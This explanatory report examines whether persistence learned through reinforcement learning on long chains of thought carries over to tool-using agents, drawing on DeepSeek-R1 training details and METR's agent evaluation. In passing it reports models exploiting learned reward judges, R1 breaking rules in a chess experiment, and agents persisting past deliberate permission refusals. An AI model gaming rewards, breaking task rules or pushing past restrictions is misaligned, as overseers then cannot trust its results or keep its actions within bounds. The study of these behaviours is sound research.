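# Whether Persistence Learned in Long Chains of Thought Carries Over to Tool-Using Agents

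## Two kinds of length and what persistence means in each

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have trained many such models to write at length before they answer. The text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer or an action is its chain of thought. Much of the recent growth in these chains comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries a problem many times, an automatic check marks each result correct or incorrect, and training makes the text that led to correct results more likely. Models also learn habits that the reward doesn't explicitly specify. They backtrack (abandon an approach and return to an earlier point), verify their own results before relying on them, and keep trying when an attempt fails.

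Developers also run the same models as agents, which work on a task through tools such as a command line or a web browser. A program called the scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, which the model uses to write its next command. An episode is one attempt at the task, from instruction to stop. Researchers call it transfer when training in one setting changes behaviour in another. The question here is whether, and how much, persistence learned on equations transfers to working through failed commands, missing files and refused permissions.

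The best-known example of these habits is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the first line. The abandoned algebra used some tokens but changed nothing outside the text, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

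Now suppose an agent has to copy a customer database to a new server, and the copy command stops halfway with the message "permission denied". The agent can run the command again, change its plan, ask the person who set the task, or stop and report. The right choice depends on facts outside the model's text, such as whether half the tables have already arrived, whether a second run would duplicate them, and whether the refusal was a temporary fault or a deliberate restriction. Going back to the first line is no longer simple, because the server has changed since then.

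In this report, persistence means the tendency to continue towards a goal after a failure when stopping is possible. It is distinct from the ability to succeed. It has two bad forms. Perseveration is repeating a failed approach without changing it, and over-persistence is continuing when stopping, reporting failure or asking would be better. Writers on agents also use the word in other senses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists six, including a task that can pause and resume and a credential that remains valid after the request it was issued for, but an agent could have all six and still quit at the first error.

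### Token horizon and interaction horizon

Two limits govern how long a model can work. The token horizon is how much text it may write before its answer is checked. The interaction horizon is how many actions and observations occur before the outcome is checked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a long token horizon, 32,768 tokens for most of its training and 65,536 after that, but its interaction horizon was a single response.

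*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), expresses the difference in terms of decision processes. In one-response training, an episode has a single step (T = 1). The prompt is the only starting state, the whole response is one action a, and training maximises the expected score E[r(a)]. In agent training, an episode has more than one step (T > 1). At step t, the model sees only part of the world's state s_t and takes an action a_t, which affects the next state, drawn from P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Training maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], with γ between 0 and 1.

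When T = 1, a chain of thought counts as a single step whether it has three hundred tokens or thirty thousand, so the objective does not penalise the model for persisting longer. When T is larger and γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the more steps the agent takes to reach it.

A chain of thought receives no new information from outside the model, even if one objects that T = 1 is only a counting convention and counts every token as an action. The episode then becomes very long, but each new state is still the old text plus one token the model generated.

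In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) varied the two lengths separately on a web-browsing agent built on Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model. To lengthen the interaction, they prompted the agent to check again whenever it declared the task complete. To lengthen the thought, they prompted it to wait and think again before each action. On 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of websites such as a shop and a map service, checking again raised success from 23% to at least 28%. Spending a comparable amount of computation on longer thought or on sampling several candidate actions gained less than 3%. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after a double check and 15% after forced extra thought, mostly to reorder subtasks. The researchers argue that the agent gets new information from a further step in the environment, while further thought reorganises what it already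 has.

A five-point gap on 62 tasks is a difference of about three tasks, so its size deserves little weight. The comparison also involved only prompting and no training, so it cannot show transfer, but it does make it hard to treat length as one quantity.

### The three habits in a tool-using episode

To backtrack in a chain of thought, a model only has to write that an approach has failed and continue from any earlier point. An agent also has to restore its environment to the earlier state. Some environments make this easy. The web agent of Shen and colleagues had a "go back" action, and a version-control system can restore earlier versions of files. But some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no copy.

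Self-verification, by contrast, is more reliable for an agent, which can run the tests, reload the page or read the file back. A model that rechecks its algebra relies on the same knowledge, and has the same blind spots, as when it wrote the algebra. But an agent's check can become outdated when the environment changes, whereas a verified line of algebra stays correct. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which background events toggle the locks on files, with notices that identify the changed file but not whether it is now locked. In some cases, an agent's earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and a later event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 such cases. With its notes removed from the prompt, it did so in 10.

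In a chain of thought, persistence means continuing to reason instead of committing to an answer. For an agent, it can mean repeating a command or finding another route, though asking for help may serve the goal better than either. Repeating the command is the simplest of these to count. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made tool calls time out at random 15% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately in 71.8% of cases while GPT-OSS 20B never did. Retrying is sensible when timeouts are random, but it would be perseveration if the refusal were permanent.

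Retrying a tool call also has consequences that rechecking a step in a chain of thought does not. Retries take time and money, they can exhaust a quota, and a customer may receive the same message twice.

The scaffold and prompt format also differ. The default chat templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 delete earlier reasoning between turns, so the model reasons at every turn but sees only its past replies, its commands and their results. The agent can see that a command failed, but it may no longer know why it chose that command or what else it had ruled out. It could repeat a mistake because that reasoning is missing, and an observer would misread the repetition as stubbornness.

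In eight-turn episodes of the lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi found that Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 22.8% of its eligible attempts without reasoning and in 1.4–2.3% with it. Keeping old reasoning in the prompt instead of deleting it made a difference of half a percentage point, with an interval that includes zero. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping it lowered violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. So most of the benefit in short episodes comes from new reasoning, and keeping old reasoning helps more as episodes lengthen. However, this is a toy task in which the full history of commands and results is always visible, and it measures rule violations rather than giving up.

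### A worked example of when to stop

In an invented example, a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and each recheck corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 2% of right ones wrong. After one recheck, the chance of a right answer is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 70.8%. After two, it is 78.1%.

The arithmetic follows a model of self-correction from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If CL is the probability of keeping a right answer and CS the probability of fixing a wrong one, accuracy after round t is Acc_t = CL × Acc_{t−1} + CS × (1 − Acc_{t−1}). It converges to CS / (1 − CL + CS), whatever the starting point. With the invented numbers, that limit is 0.30 / 0.32, or 93.75%, and each recheck raises accuracy toward it. The researchers reported that the formula closely fit five rounds of actual self-correction on eight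 models and eight datasets. In each round they asked the question again without outside feedback, and they leave open whether long chains of thought behave the same way.

Suppose the same task is in an environment where each retry has a 10% risk of ruining it permanently. The success rate is then 0.9 × 70.8% = 63.7% with one retry and 0.81 × 78.1% = 63.3% with two, so the best policy is to stop after one.

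If p is the agent's current chance of being right, stopping yields p, while one more retry yields 0.9 × (0.98p + 0.30 × (1 − p)), or 0.27 + 0.612p. Retrying is better only while p is below 69.6%. The agent starts at 60%, so it should retry. If the task survives, p rises to 70.8% and the agent should stop. If it instead followed the policy that works in thought and retried ten times, its chance of success would be 32.4%, compared with 93.0% after ten rechecks in thought.

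That agent retries blindly. Suppose instead that the environment truthfully reports after each attempt whether the result is wrong, and the agent retries only when it is. Retrying is still dangerous, but it no longer puts right answers at risk.

| Rechecks or retries | In thought | In an environment, no feedback | In an environment, reliable error report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
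| 1 | 70.8% | 63.7% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 63.3% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 60.6% | 81.9% |

With a reliable report, it is worth continuing after every failure provided that a ruined task is no worse than a failed one, but often it is worse. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI observes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

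Real agents also stop improving or get worse when allowed more steps, but for different reasons. *UltraHorizon* (2025) reports that the model GLM-4.5 scored 7.30 in a grid-exploration game with 125 steps allowed and 6.56 with 150. In a simulated genetics laboratory, it did best with the smallest limit, 25 steps. The paper attributes this to the agent gathering more information than it can digest, not to the task being ruined. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, found plateaus on two sets of tool-using tasks, where returns shrink past a certain number of interactions while the cost keeps growing linearly.

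### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose that after training on mathematics, a model keeps going where it used to stop. When the copy command fails, the agent works for another twenty steps until it has copied the tables. This could happen for several reasons.

The general-disposition hypothesis is that training has instilled a tendency to continue whenever a goal remains unmet, whether the model is reasoning or using tools. If so, we would expect the agent to continue even when it ought to stop, for instance when "permission denied" reflects a deliberate rule.

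Under the format-bound hypothesis, the model has learned a skill specific to its chain of thought. It doubts and rechecks itself while reasoning, but issues commands much as it did before. The extra persistence should therefore shrink when the model runs with reasoning switched off, or when it learns of a failure from a tool's output rather than through its own doubts.

Under the competence hypothesis, a model can do better without becoming more persistent. It reads the error message correctly, picks a second approach that works, and never reaches the point where its predecessor quit. Its episodes may grow longer because it gets further, or shorter because it makes fewer errors, so the number of steps is weak evidence of whether persistence changed. It is more informative to compare what the two models choose to do just after a failure, when both face the same situation with similar chances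 of success.

A real model could show some of each.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Training a model on equations changes the same weights it later uses to produce shell commands, so transfer is possible. Sharing weights does not make transfer likely, however, because models are very good at keeping contexts separate, as when the same model writes French for one user and Python for another.

A better argument is that one policy (the model's rule for choosing what to write next) produces both thoughts and actions. The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines the agent's possible outputs as the union of free text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and commands, which can query or change it. If training has made "let me check that" common in the reasoning, the command that follows will often be a check. Mouseli and Moayedi have evidence that reasoning influences action in this way. They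 gave their agent reasoning written for a history that differed from its own in one lock value, and the agent acted on that reasoning even though it conflicted with its own history. A habit of thought can therefore affect actions through the text itself, even if the model has no general disposition to persist.

When a model is rewarded only for a correct final result, it gains nothing by conceding, because an honest "I could not solve this" scores the same as a wrong answer. Continuing until the goal is met is a simple policy that fits this reward, and it isn't specific to math problems or shell tasks. The main dispute is whether training produces this simple policy or a set of narrower ones that earn the same reward.

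Two analogies lend some support to the idea that persistence transfers. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes a method that gradually raises the number of interaction turns during training, and likens the planning, reflection and backtracking that longer horizons encourage to the growth of chains of thought in reasoning models. But similar habits that develop under separate training have not transferred from one setting to the other. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reports that beneficial traits trained on realistic scenarios generalised beyond the training domains and held up under adversarial pressure. This shows that reinforcement learning can instil broad traits, but the training aimed at those traits, whereas any disposition left by mathematical training is a by-product of training for answers.

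### Reasons to doubt it

The plainest objection is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not use tools during training. It wrote every token in its context after the prompt, so it never had to respond to an error message it had not written. Its only cue to backtrack was a sign in its own reasoning that a step looked wrong.

The cues for stopping also differ. On a mathematics problem, the model stops once, when it ends its reasoning and gives an answer. An agent ends its reasoning at every turn, and it must take a separate action to end the episode, such as issuing a "done" command or handing the task back to the user. Training can therefore teach a model precisely when to stop thinking without teaching it when to stop acting.

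Other arguments start from which tasks suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay from early 2025, argues that the method works best where a program can easily verify solutions, and predicts that reliable computer-control agents will arrive significantly later than strong reasoning models. This implies that skill in one area will not automatically carry over to the other, but the argument is about where training signal is plentiful and does not address persistence itself. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* also separates scaling up reasoning training from training on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, arguing that the two teach the model different things.

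In *A Bear Case* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis went further and predicted that reinforcement learning would make language models reliable in some fixed environments but that they would fail outside them. He pointed to game-playing agents that got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. These loops fit poorly with the claim that agents lack persistence, because an agent in a loop has not given up. It continues without backtracking, which is perseveration. If Ruthenis described the agents of early 2025 correctly, they failed to change their approach. His wider pessimism now looks too strong, since by July 2026 OpenAI was describing a long-running model that could solve difficult, open-ended problems. But OpenAI had trained that model for long-running tasks, so its success does not show what training on mathematics alone would have taught it.

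*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* is the broadest test of transfer so far. It covers more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on tasks that include agent planning, and finds that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to carry their gains to other domains. This weighs most against the competence hypothesis, because competence that does not transfer cannot make a model appear persistent in other domains. It does not rule out the general-disposition hypothesis, since a model can try harder without scoring better.

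Whether persistence carries over therefore depends largely on what triggered the "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's algebra. If the trigger was something like an unmet goal, a server's error message is another instance of it. If the trigger was a pattern specific to the model's own derivations, the error message is new text, and the model will respond with whatever it learned elsewhere.

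## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: what longer reasoning taught the model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to continue text. Developers usually train a base model on many worked answers before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected human examples would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habits must therefore come from the base model's training text or from the reward, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

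### One step of the training

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training process in which each step uses 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Each question comes in a short template with instructions to reason before answering and to mark off each part with tags. The model writes 16 answers to each question, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program gives each answer one reward for a correct result and another, equally weighted, for using the tags properly. The researchers chose not to have a second neural network judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training.

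The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If r_i is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. Two further terms restrain it. One limits how much any single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it began.

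Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward is then the same for every answer, so subtracting the mean removes it. The correctness rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training weights a rare success on a hard question heavily. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it never solves, including when to give up on them.

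### Why the answers grow longer

Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers include a recheck, and that 3 of these are correct, compared with 1 of the 8 without a recheck. The advantages of the answers with a recheck add up to 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about 2.3, and those of the other answers add up to about −2.3. The update therefore makes rechecking more likely, although rechecking itself earns no reward. More answers contain a recheck in the next round, and if rechecking still helps, the update makes it more likely again. Answers grow longer as a by-product wherever the extra text makes a correct result more likely.

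The choice of algorithm also affects answer length. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, applies the penalty for drift at every token as part of the reward, and DeepSeek's researchers note that this may discourage long answers. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a bias in the other direction. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, so a wrong answer is penalized less per token the longer it is. In the example above, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens would lose 0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens would lose a tenth of that. A correct answer gains more per token when it is short. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the usual GRPO and with a version that removes both this division and the division by the standard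 deviation. Length rose along with reward in both runs. With the usual version, however, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, and wrong answers on test problems were much longer than with the modified version.

Long answers are not necessarily a sign of persistence. A model trained with the biased version might write at length when it is failing because of how the update averages over tokens, rather than because it has learned to pursue a goal. It is unclear whether this happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, but the code may differ from the formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's formula does not.

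### What changed during the run

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps and tracked its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem. The gains came mostly on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

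The average response also grew steadily longer over the run. At step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped because DeepSeek raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536. A response that hits the limit before it reaches a result can't earn the reward for correctness, so the higher limit presumably let some long attempts succeed that would previously have failed.

To see whether the reasoning had changed, the researchers counted uses of ten words that three experts had picked as signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to seven-fold over training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers call this sudden increase an "aha moment" and illustrate it with the equation from the previous section.

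These counts are weaker evidence of reflection than they seem, because "but" and "however" are common in text that involves no reflection, and the answers were also getting longer. On 500 MATH problems, Liu and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Wrong answers also grew about eightfold. If DeepSeek's count is a total per answer, the added length could account for the entire five- to seven-fold rise, without reflective words becoming more frequent relative to length. The two teams may not have used the same questions, so this comparison is rough. The rise of "wait" from almost no use to frequent use is hard to explain by length alone. But its spikes come close to the step at which the token limit doubled, so the new limit may have contributed to them.

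DeepSeek's researchers report that the model came to verify its results, reflect on earlier steps and explore alternative approaches within a single response, and that these behaviours "appeared to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning. They don't mention refusing to give up in either the main text or the supplementary analysis of reasoning behaviour. Persistence is a later interpretation of the results, and the paper contains no measurement that would support it. Average response length and word counts don't isolate the moments just after a failed attempt, where persistence would show.

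### Whether the habits emerged or were there already

To test whether reflection emerged from reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, on the 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own template. They found a fair amount of reflection before any reinforcement learning. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model breaks off and writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gives a correct formula. To count such cases across several base models, they combined a narrow list of phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", with another language model's judgement. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. Nearly all the base models already showed some reflection.

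The base model probably learned this from its training text. DeepSeek says the text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people reasoning through problems. It also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose.

Reinforcement learning still had a large effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model and was much more accurate. But the evidence better supports saying that training amplified the base model's reflection than that reflection emerged during training.

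In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) show how much the results of training depend on the base model. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after identical training Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed more of four behaviours than Llama did: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

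The researchers then gave Llama a short round of supervised training on examples of these behaviours, and after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong solution, provided the reasoning contained the right behaviours. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, left it at 30–35%. The behaviours therefore mattered more than correct answers, and extra length without them did not help. This supports treating persistence and competence as separate, since examples with wrong solutions could still teach Llama to backtrack.

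In the models that had seen all four behaviours, training also strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. DeepSeek's model trained without tools, so the reward could directly strengthen backtracking in a derivation but not recovery from a failed command. Any improvement in that kind of recovery would have to come from generalisation. A different task might also have favoured a different mix of behaviours.

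Reflection may also not help the trained model much. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the answers with reflection to those without. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Because the comparison is between answers to the same question, the result can't be explained by the model reflecting more on harder questions, but the model may still reflect more in attempts that are already going badly. The researchers add that reflection may have been useful during training by leading the model to try a wider range of approaches, even where it adds little afterwards.

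### Persistence and giving up inside the chain of thought

If reinforcement learning produced a general tendency to keep going, that tendency should appear first in the reasoning, where the model can stop at any point and answer. The most detailed study of this is *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), which examines DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek also trained R1 on reasoning examples that people had helped to edit, so some of its style may come from those edits.

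DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought follow a regular pattern. The model restates the problem, works out a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer one or more times before it commits. Some of these later cycles try a new approach, but many repeat earlier reasoning, which the researchers call rumination. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as many white. DeepSeek-R1 gets 3 at once, then checks three times whether "half that much" could mean something else, and gets 3 each time. On a harder problem, about seating eight people round a table, its first answer of 720 is correct. It then tries another method, gets 240, and by the twentieth cycle has reached 480.

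The researchers found that the model ruminated more on harder problems, repeating five-word sequences more often within a chain of thought and using a less varied vocabulary. In some failures on a programming task with a large codebase, it perseverated in the plain sense, returning to the same impasse in what looked like an endless loop. The robe problem is a little different because the model repeats a check that has already succeeded.

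Longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 chains of thought for each of the 30 AIME problems and sorted them by length. For many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared when the model multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. It nearly always succeeded with smaller numbers and nearly always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits, however long it reasoned.

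The researchers suggest two reasons why the longest chains do badly. The model may persist on a wrong path until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it, and replace it. In the second case, self-verification does the damage, as in the previous section's worked example, where each recheck spoiled 2% of right answers. The correlation doesn't show that length causes failure, though, since a model that is stuck will naturally write more.

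There is better evidence that DeepSeek-R1 often keeps reasoning after it stops being useful. On grade-school problems it used 1,388 tokens on average. Cutting its reasoning short and making it answer saved nearly half the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the model to keep to a token budget worked poorly.

However, DeepSeek-R1 does usually decline to answer when it has no basis for one. Marjanović and colleagues gave it 100 factual questions, each with an irrelevant passage, and it declined to answer 94% of them. DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in long reasoning, declined 93%. In this small test, training in long reasoning did not make the model less likely to decline. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more when the passage was irrelevant, about 1,311 tokens compared with about 199 when the passage contained the answer.

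#### Dropping an approach too early

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argue that reasoning models have almost the opposite fault, abandoning promising lines of reasoning too soon, which they call underthinking. They split the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wherever the model changed its approach. On average, incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more changes of approach. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview started on a workable method within 411 tokens, dropped it, tried 24 more approaches, and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with more premature switching on harder problems and in incorrect responses.

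Frequent switching could also mean that the model has no good idea to stick with. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues had two other models judge whether each abandoned line could have led to the right answer, and found at least one such line in over 70% of wrong answers. The judges' error rate weakens this evidence. In a check on 55 thoughts that had led to wrong answers, they wrongly approved about 18%. If their errors were independent, they would approve at least one line in 63% of answers with five hopeless lines, and in 99% of answers with twenty-five.

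A second result from the same study is more convincing. When the researchers lowered the probability of words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", QwQ-32B-Preview became more accurate without retraining. This suggests that some of the approaches it had been abandoning were worth pursuing.

A model can show both rumination and underthinking. It can persist with a problem but abandon every approach to it, and then return to one it has already tried. In an agent, this would look like a long series of different commands, each abandoned at the first difficulty.

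#### Less effort on the hardest puzzles

Persistence towards the goal also has a limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks between pegs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, until accuracy collapsed to near zero. Around that point they began to use fewer tokens, although they were well below the limit of about 64,000 that the researchers had set for most of them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a puzzle, it often fixed on an early wrong answer and used the rest of its tokens without correcting it.

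This looks like giving up, and it counts against the idea that these models continue whenever a goal remains unmet. Critics replied that giving up may have been sensible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, and suggests that the models used fewer tokens because they had implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to the demand that models write out every move. A tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, which would not fit within 64,000 tokens even at three tokens per move. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though the paper describes this test as preliminary.

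The replies weaken the case that the models cannot reason, which was the main dispute, but they do less to explain why effort falls. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi always has a solution and needs only 255 moves, yet *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* finds that the sharp decline on that puzzle starts at about this size. A program is also easier to write than a list of moves, so success at writing one doesn't explain why the models cut short their work on the list.

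The way GRPO calculates its updates suggests one possible explanation, at least for DeepSeek-R1. Training strengthens long reasoning on questions the model sometimes solves, but provides no signal on questions it never solves. A model trained this way would learn to keep trying on problems where that had worked, and its behaviour on problems it never solved would be whatever carried over from them. None of these studies tested this explanation, and all the models in them date from 2025 or earlier. If the explanation is right, the model learned something narrower than a rule of never giving up, even within the chain of thought.

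## DeepSeek-R1 run as an agent

DeepSeek-R1 is an early natural test of whether persistence learned in reasoning transfers to agent work. DeepSeek trained it heavily on reasoning, in alternating rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning, but did little to prepare it to work as an agent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt takes long enough to slow training. If learning to reason at length is enough to teach a model to work through failed commands, R1 should handle them much better than DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built from the same base.

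The comparison between R1 and V3 is imperfect because V3 had its own supervised training and reinforcement learning, while R1 reused some of V3's supervised data and was trained on some code-engineering data late in the process. Still, the two models share a base, and the largest known difference between them is how much reasoning training they received.

### How METR ran the test

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do autonomously, ran R1 as an agent and published *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* in March 2025. The report covers 76 tasks in areas such as cyberattacks, machine-learning research and general software engineering. The tasks take a person between five minutes and eight hours, and a program scores each one. An agent can't complete any of them in a single answer, so it has to run commands, read the output and adjust.

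R1 had no built-in way to call a tool, so METR told it to write its commands as marked blocks of code. At each step, R1 wrote a plan. It then proposed six commands, three based on the plan and, for variety, three that were not. It rated each proposal twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold ran the command with the highest average. The loop then started again with the new output in the history. A run could last 10 hours and use 8 million tokens.

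This loop limits what the test can reveal about persistence because, if anything, it should have made both persistence and backtracking easier. R1 could end a task early only by proposing the "submit" command and then rating it above its other proposals. The three commands that ignored the plan also gave R1 an alternative to a failing approach at every step, whether or not it would have looked for one unprompted.

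### A two-minute difference

METR summarises each model's results as a 50% time horizon. It first times human experts on the tasks, or estimates the time where it has no successful human attempt. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%. If the fit uses the logarithm of task length, the curve has the form

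P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

R1's horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's slightly under 33. With β = 1, chosen here for illustration, R1 would complete a 35-minute task 50% of the time and V3 48.5% of the time. METR reports a smaller gap on a different set of tasks. The token limits may also have favoured R1. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports a horizon of about 30 minutes for V3 on a slightly different set of 83 tasks, with each run limited to 2 million tokens. If METR reused those runs for the later comparison, R1's token limit was four times V3's, and its horizon was about two minutes longer.

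A time horizon of 35 minutes describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take humans. The model may finish such a task much faster, or run for hours and fail. Because the time horizon measures ability, the near-tie mostly counts against the idea that competence learned in reasoning carries over to agents.

METR found that OpenAI's early reasoning model, o1-preview, was a much better agent than its chat model GPT-4o, and called the much smaller gap between DeepSeek's models surprising. But OpenAI may have trained o1-preview on things that help an agent directly, in which case its lead over GPT-4o would be weak evidence of transfer.

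METR also ran R1 on six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems in which the agent tries to improve a starting program. With 16 hours per task, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. V3 had reached the 24th percentile with 8 hours. METR considered R1 only slightly better than V3 and well below o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR built R1's 16-hour RE-Bench score from half-hour runs. It launched two runs for a one-hour budget, four for two hours and so on, and kept the best score, so the 16-hour score is the best of 32 separate attempts. The agent started afresh in each run, so it couldn't learn from earlier failures. The result therefore shows how much R1 gained from having many tries, not from persisting with one.

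### Trying again without recovering

METR's reading of the transcripts is more direct evidence about persistence than either score. METR wrote that R1 was "not good at recovering from mistakes", whether in its code or its choice of approach. R1 failed to debug its own code over multiple attempts, and METR thought it would probably have done better by starting over.

R1 did not give up in those runs, since it made several attempts at a bug, but it lacked the backtracking that DeepSeek-R1-Zero became famous for in algebra. R1 was better at writing code than at repairing it once it had failed, so a general weakness at programming does not explain the problem. METR found that R1 could sometimes write a medium-length program correctly on the first attempt.

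V3 sometimes repeated the same action a very large number of times, which METR compared to the behaviour of a base model. METR's list of common failures for R1 doesn't include this looping. Reasoning training may have made the agent less repetitive without making it good at fixing its mistakes, but METR didn't count how often either model repeated itself, so the only evidence for this is two short lists of impressions.

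R1's chains of thought showed the habits it had learned in training. METR describes the chains as long and rambling, with R1 second-guessing itself and redoing work. R1 kept reasoning at length even when told that its token budget was nearly gone. As the format-bound hypothesis predicts, it doubted and rechecked itself while reasoning but did not apply the same scrutiny to a course of action that kept failing.

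The transcripts can also be read in other ways. METR notes that many runs showed minimal activity and little progress. Some of those agents may have given up, while others may have failed to produce a usable command or used up their budget on thinking. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how each run ended and what R1 did after each failed command. There was also little sign of over-persistence. A brief manual review of some RE-Bench runs found no cheating by R1 to raise its score, although R1 broke the rules in a separate chess experiment.

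### Contest problems and software repositories

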